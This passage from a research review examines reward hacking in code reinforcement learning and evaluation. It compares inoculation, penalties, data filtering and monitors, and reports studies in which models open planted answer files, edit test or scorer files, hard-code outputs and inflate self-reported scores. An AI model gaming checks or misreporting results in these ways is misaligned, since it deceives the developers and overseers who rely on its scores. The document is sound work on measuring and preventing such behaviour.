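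At test time, the label gave the suggestibility as zero. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 52.6% before training, 51.5% after training without labels, and 48.4% after training with shuffled labels. The flawed reward alone therefore did not improve accuracy. The share of false agreements fell from 47.9% to 21.6%.

The average covers nine runs with different seeds, of which six learned to respond strongly to the label and three kept agreeing with users. If those three stayed near 50%, the other six averaged about 86%. A model of this size can surely add two digits, so the gain probably reflects an ability it already had but had not been using.

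The method also requires more of the developer than inoculation does, because someone has to know how suggestible the evaluator was on each example. For about half the values of *s*, the right answer already earned more reward, so the model could extrapolate from examples where honest work was the better strategy. There would be no such examples if a loophole always earned more reward than honest work.

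A second experiment fine-tuned a model on politically slanted articles. With labels that named the slant, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model, before this fine-tuning, did so 82.0% of the time. The labels reduced the damage from the slanted data but didn't improve on the original model. Harris and colleagues did not compare their method with inoculation or test it on code.

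### Removing hacked examples

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the few hacked examples from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, even though the loophole was still open. The final true reward was about 78%, the highest of any method they tried.

Filtering requires reliably checking every example once before training, while a penalty requires a detector that runs throughout training. In this puzzle the detector can be very simple, because every hack changes one of the files and can be found by comparing that file with the original.

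Penalties did help beyond the puzzle. As Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty, the policy's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earned 0.25 points, compared with 0 for a failed attempt and 1 for a correct solution. Hacking therefore still had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on problems that the policy solved less than a quarter of the time. With the smallest penalty, this was true of any problem the policy solved less than three-quarters of the time, which probably explains why larger penalties worked better.

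I would try filtering first wherever someone can check the data, but it works only when the fine-tuning data introduces the hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack the same puzzle without any fine-tuning, so a cleaner dataset would not have removed the cause.

### Adding examples with incorrect tests

Developers can also add examples that teach a policy to distrust bad feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, trained models to revise programs over several turns. After each attempt, the model saw one visible test that its program had failed. The reward depended mainly on hidden tests, so the weakness was in this feedback, not in the main scoring.

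The researchers created incorrect tests by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests whose outputs differed, so no correct program could pass either one. They then counted the revisions in which a model, after seeing such a test, changed its program to pass it while still passing all the correct visible tests.

Reinforcement learning on correct tests alone increased the number of these revisions from 229 to 855 for Qwen3-8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Adding examples with incorrect tests to the training data reduced the counts to 85 for Qwen3-8B and 119 for R1-Distill 8B. The new examples were easy to produce because the researchers only had to rerun existing programs on the altered tests.

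These counts need careful interpretation because one problem can contribute many revisions. GPT-5, which the researchers also tested, made 879 revisions on only 30 problems.

When some visible tests were wrong, Qwen3-8B hacked less and wrote better programs with the added examples. Its hidden-test pass rate rose from 47.7% on the first attempt to 50.5% after eight revisions, whereas without the examples it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. Both models also improved on a set of ordinary competition problems. On the 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, R1-Distill improved and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues regard that drop as a trade-off for robustness, but a small drop on so few problems could also be chance.

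This behaviour may not be reward hacking, because hidden tests supplied most of the reward and following a wrong test would usually have lowered the score in training. In most of the models, the most common error was to change the program so that it solved a different problem, as if its first reading of the task had been wrong. That looks more like over-reliance on the feedback than cheating. The hard-coded answers are closer to the hacks in the other experiments, and in Qwen3-8B they fell from 435 to 15.

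The method worked because the reward came from hidden tests, so the model could earn it by ignoring an incorrect visible test. If the reward came from the incorrect tests, training on the same examples would teach the model to satisfy them.

### Hacking rate and real performance compared

The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of hacking, so only the four rows below from Khalifa and colleagues can be used to rank methods.

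| Change | Study | Hacking at test | Real performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation, fine-tuning on hacks | Wichers and colleagues | Lower than without it | Higher than without it |
| Inoculation against malice, fine-tuning on hacks | Tan and colleagues | Persisted | Not measured |
| Inoculation, reinforcement learning | Khalifa and colleagues | Almost none | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Mild prohibition | Khalifa and colleagues | Below 20% | About 40% |
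| Strict prohibition | Khalifa and colleagues | Below 20% | Zero |
| Hacked examples removed | Khalifa and colleagues | Near zero | About 78% |
| Inoculation, reinforcement learning | *Steering RL Training* | From low to almost complete | Lowest with the most protective prompt |
| Inoculation in production training | Anthropic | Not measured | Not measured |
| Evaluator labels, addition | Harris and colleagues | False agreement down from 48% to 22% | Up from 52% to 74% |
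| Examples with incorrect tests | Chen and colleagues | Down from 855 to 85 revisions, and from 196 to 119 | Mostly higher, with one slight fall |

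## When do held-out tests misstate real performance?

Held-out tests misstate real performance if the tests are faulty, if the policy can reach the tests or the answers, if developers report the same score they used to pick the policy, or if passing the tests isn't enough to do the job. All of these raise the score, except that some faulty tests reject correct work and lower it. Inaccurate scores can still rank two policies correctly if the error is about the same for both, but hacking often makes the errors unequal.

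### Tests that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

Let *p* be the share of problems the policy really solves, *a* the share of its wrong answers that the tests accept, and *b* the share of its correct answers that they reject. Then

```
measured rate = p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a
              = a + p(1 - a - b)
```

The table applies this to an invented policy that really solves 40% of its problems.

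| Tests | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Too weak | 10% | 0% | 46% |
| Too strict | 0% | 20% | 32% |
| Both faults | 10% | 20% | 38% |

In the last row the two errors nearly cancel, so a believable score doesn't show that the tests are sound.

#### How often tests accept wrong code

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how easily wrong code passes the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Developers use such tests to reward and evaluate policies. An attacker model read the issue, the tests and part of the official fix, then proposed patches (sets of code changes) meant to pass without solving the issue. Rajan counted a passing patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the official fix on at least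 one input.

The June 2026 version of the audit reported that 28.6% of 49 tasks accepted a wrong patch. The November version lowered this to 22.4% because the attacker's only passing patches on three tasks were essentially the official fix.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 22.4%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% on the same tasks. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the official fix, as a policy in training normally couldn't, it averaged 32.0%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives to the official fix. The three rates fall to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2% if we count only patches that behave differently from the official fix on inputs the issue describes.

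These figures show how far the tests can be exploited, which can be much further than ordinary models exploit them. Rajan also examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, leaving out copies of the official fix, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, an attacker got a wrong patch accepted on 8% of the tasks, but reviewers confirmed only 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches from leading models as wrong. No person checked these verdicts, and Rajan treats the 0.9% as a lower bound. Still, weak tests probably add a few points at most to an ordinary model's score, but they could add much more to the score of a policy that has learned to look for weaknesses.

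#### How often tests reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* showed in 2026. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved over 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, so they would reject many correct solutions. A test for `second_largest` would have this fault if it required the program to call `sorted`.

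The 59.4% figure isn't representative of the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the 500, and any flaws in the other 362 would add to that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had put the share of flawed problems at only 5% to 10%, partly because project maintainers had accepted the official fixes. Their acceptance is good evidence that the fixes work, but not that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

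#### Checking the tests

An evaluator can look for tests that reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones by running every test on several solutions known to be correct and several known to be wrong. Adding tests without this check can fix one of these faults but introduce the other. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the official fix. Asking a judge model whether a test worked was a poor substitute for running it, since only 31 of the judge's 61 claims that a test blocked a wrong patch were right.

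Problems that no policy solves are worth checking first for flaws. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among problems its model never solved than among those it solved often. Some of the low-quality tasks had instructions too vague to act on, and others had tests unrelated to the instructions.

#### When faulty tests still rank policies correctly

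If two policies have the same *a* and *b*, the measured difference between the policies is the true difference multiplied by 1 - *a* - *b*. With both faults from the table, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 7. The policies are still ranked in the right order, but the lead is harder to distinguish from chance.

Held-out tests can rank two policies in the wrong order if the worse policy's wrong answers pass more often. Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct answers from both policies. An honest policy solves 50% of the problems and 5% of its wrong answers pass, so it scores 42.5%. A hacking policy solves only 40%, but 30% of its wrong answers pass, so it scores 50%. This reversal is most likely when the held-out tests share a weakness with the training tests, for instance because the same person or model wrote both.

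### Tests and answers within the policy's reach

CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, describes two ways an agent can cheat on an evaluation. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates, such as a published answer. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a loophole in the automatic scorer.

In 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own evaluations and confirmed few successful cases of cheating on most benchmarks. Across 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice solved an issue by reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that suited the tests but didn't really fix the issue. Attempts were much more common. For example, several models edited the test files, but this didn't raise their scores because the scorer restored the files before grading. CAISI warns that its search may have missed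 cases. It also cites a larger effect found by the evaluator Scale AI, where models' performance dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

#### Planted answers in Terminal Bench

Newer agents often open the answers when they can. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) took 89 tasks from a command-line benchmark and added a folder to each one containing the official solution and the tests. File watchers recorded every access. Five agents attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, three of which appear below. The percentages are the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

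| Model | No added instruction | General warning to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the watchers cover only the planted files. If an agent exploited some other weakness in a task, the run would count as free of hacking. But the bounds apply to these altered tasks, and agents might hack less on the original tasks, which don't include a folder of answers.

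A note in the folder explained what the test files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without added instructions, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The model was hardly deceptive, but its score would still be weak evidence about whether it could do the task unaided.

Differences in how often models hack matter most for rankings. Suppose two policies can each solve 40% of the tasks unaided, but one opens the official solution in 12% of its runs and the other in 60%. If opening it guarantees a pass and is equally likely on easy and hard tasks, they score 47% and 76%. Roth and colleagues found more hacking on harder tasks, which would inflate both scores further.

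#### A reversed ranking after reinforcement learning

The Qwen Team trained a coding model by reinforcement learning with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the official fix. Which training setup ranks higher depends on whether passes that used shortcuts count. The team reports passes with and without a flagged shortcut separately, and the two add up to the ordinary pass rate.

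| Benchmark | Training | Ordinary pass rate | Passes without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No monitor | 77.8% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Monitor | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No monitor | 74.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Monitor | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No monitor | 54.0% | 33.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Monitor | 50.4% | 50.3% |

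The policy trained without the monitor has a higher ordinary pass rate on all three benchmarks than the policy trained with it, but scores lower on all three if shortcuts count as failures. A developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor hurt performance.

The last column rescores old answers, so it gives no credit for problems the policy hacked but could have solved. Training and scoring also used the same kind of monitor, so a policy that had learned shortcuts the monitor misses would appear not to hack. Rerunning both policies with the known shortcuts closed would be a fairer comparison.

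#### Isolating the evaluation

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs coding evaluations fully offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations can install packages and reach a short list of approved sites. The centre also recommends protecting the files used in scoring, removing leftover files that reveal solutions, adding tests the agent doesn't know about, and reviewing the record of what the agent did. If the real job involves looking things up, an evaluation that blocks access may understate what the agent can do.

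In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (September 2026), Huang, Xu and colleagues measured how much reward hacking an isolated evaluator catches. They gave 17 models 38 tasks that ranged from writing up an experiment to speeding up a sorting program. Each task had a scorer that the agent could read and sometimes edit. A separate evaluator, in a container the agent couldn't enter, recomputed the result on data the agent had never seen.

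Without being told to, the models hacked in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific program. In one research task, the agent had to build its own evaluation of a given model. When Huang and colleagues later permitted hacking, twelve of the models reported a score of about 0.85 on this task, although the evaluated model scored 0.46 on held-out data.

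That later experiment used 16 tasks with pass marks above the best score the researchers had reached honestly. The agent passed using a confirmed exploit in 505 of 677 attempts. In 467 of those, the isolated rerun showed a large gap between the agent's score and the recomputed one, but the other 38 (7.5%) passed the rerun too.

Fresh data works best against hacks that depend on particular answers. Across this experiment and a follow-up, only 5.6% of hacks that used leaked test answers passed the rerun, compared with 29.7% of those that tampered with the scorer. The true share that passes may be higher, because the panel of models that confirmed the hacks was shown the rerun's results and may have missed exploits that those results didn't reveal.

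### Choosing a policy by its held-out score

Huang and colleagues compare reward hacking in research to *p-hacking*, in which researchers try several analyses and report the favourable ones. Developers can do something similar by accident when they use held-out scores to choose between policies. The chosen policy's score then tends to be too high, even if the tests are perfect and no policy cheats.

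Suppose a developer saves 20 *checkpoints*, copies of a policy from different points in training, and tests each on 200 held-out problems. Every checkpoint has a true solve rate of 20%. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 checkpoint scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. With a standard error of 2.83 points, that is about 5.3 points, so a developer who reports the best checkpoint will typically claim about 25% for a policy that solves 20%. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints.

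| Checkpoints compared | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement, in points | 0 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Checkpoints from one training run tend to pass and fail the same problems, so their errors are correlated. Shared luck raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 - *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, the 5.3-point overstatement falls to about 2.6 points.

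Selection usually finds a better policy when the checkpoints differ in true performance. Suppose their true solve rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the standard error. The best score would average about 27.5%, but the checkpoint behind it would have a true solve rate of about 23.7%. The developer would gain almost 4 points of real performance but report a gain of more than 7.

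The same thing happens when researchers compare prompts, penalty sizes or whole methods on one test set, as Wu and Tang did with different strengths of their method.

Selection affects rankings when one method gets more tries than another. If a developer reports the best of 20 checkpoints for a safety method but has only one checkpoint for the clean baseline, the safety method could appear 5 points better without being any better. Giving each method the same number of tries removes most of this bias, but a method whose scores vary more from checkpoint to checkpoint still gains more from picking the best one.

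The remedy is to reserve a final set of problems and use it only once. The developer picks a checkpoint with the first 200 problems, then tests it on 200 new ones. In the original example, the final score would average 20%, still with a standard error of 2.8 points. If the developer dislikes the result and tries another checkpoint, the final set has become part of the selection and no longer gives an unbiased score.

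### Passing code that people can't use

Even sound tests that the policy cannot reach check only what their writers thought to check. A version of `second_largest` could sort the caller's own list and return the right value every time. It would pass all ten held-out tests but leave the list in a different order, which could break the rest of the program. *The Verification Horizon* says that unit tests in general take few resources to run and are fairly hard to game, but cover only a small part of what the user wants.

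METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much this matters for real software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written the code. They decided whether they would merge each change and gave the main reason if they wouldn't.

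Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24 points higher than their merge rates on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the issue. The gap was similar when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

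METR also looked for the opposite error by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a change the maintainers would accept on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit examined a harder set of problems and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had written one, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. With only 27 issues, the true rate in METR's study could also be as high as about 18%.

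The 24 points don't measure a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

#### Whether the tests still rank the models

METR's results show that the error can differ between models, though METR doesn't dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems, 61 and 60 out of 95. But METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than that of the Anthropic models, so a project maintainer might not consider the two models equal.

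Comparisons between versions of one model, such as a clean baseline and a run with a safety method, are probably more reliable than comparisons between different models, because the versions start with the same coding habits. They could still mislead if the safety method changes those habits, since tests that check only outputs wouldn't detect a change in style. A monitor whose false alarms follow a pattern can cause such a change.

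#### Adding human or model review

An evaluator can have experts review a random sample of passing answers, mixed with work already known to be good. This shows how much the test score overstates usable work, and whether the overstatement is similar across policies. The sample can only be as large as the experts have time to review.

Judge models can review far more answers and may be good enough to rank policies, but they may be a poor guide to whether a single answer works. The Qwen Team had judge models grade web pages against checklists that covered appearance and layout as well as function. The judges' ranking of eight models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages.

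A judge may also stop being accurate once a policy trains against it. When the Qwen Team rewarded a policy using judges that saw only code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. A policy trained with a judge that clicked through the page in a browser didn't do this, and it did better on held-out tasks.
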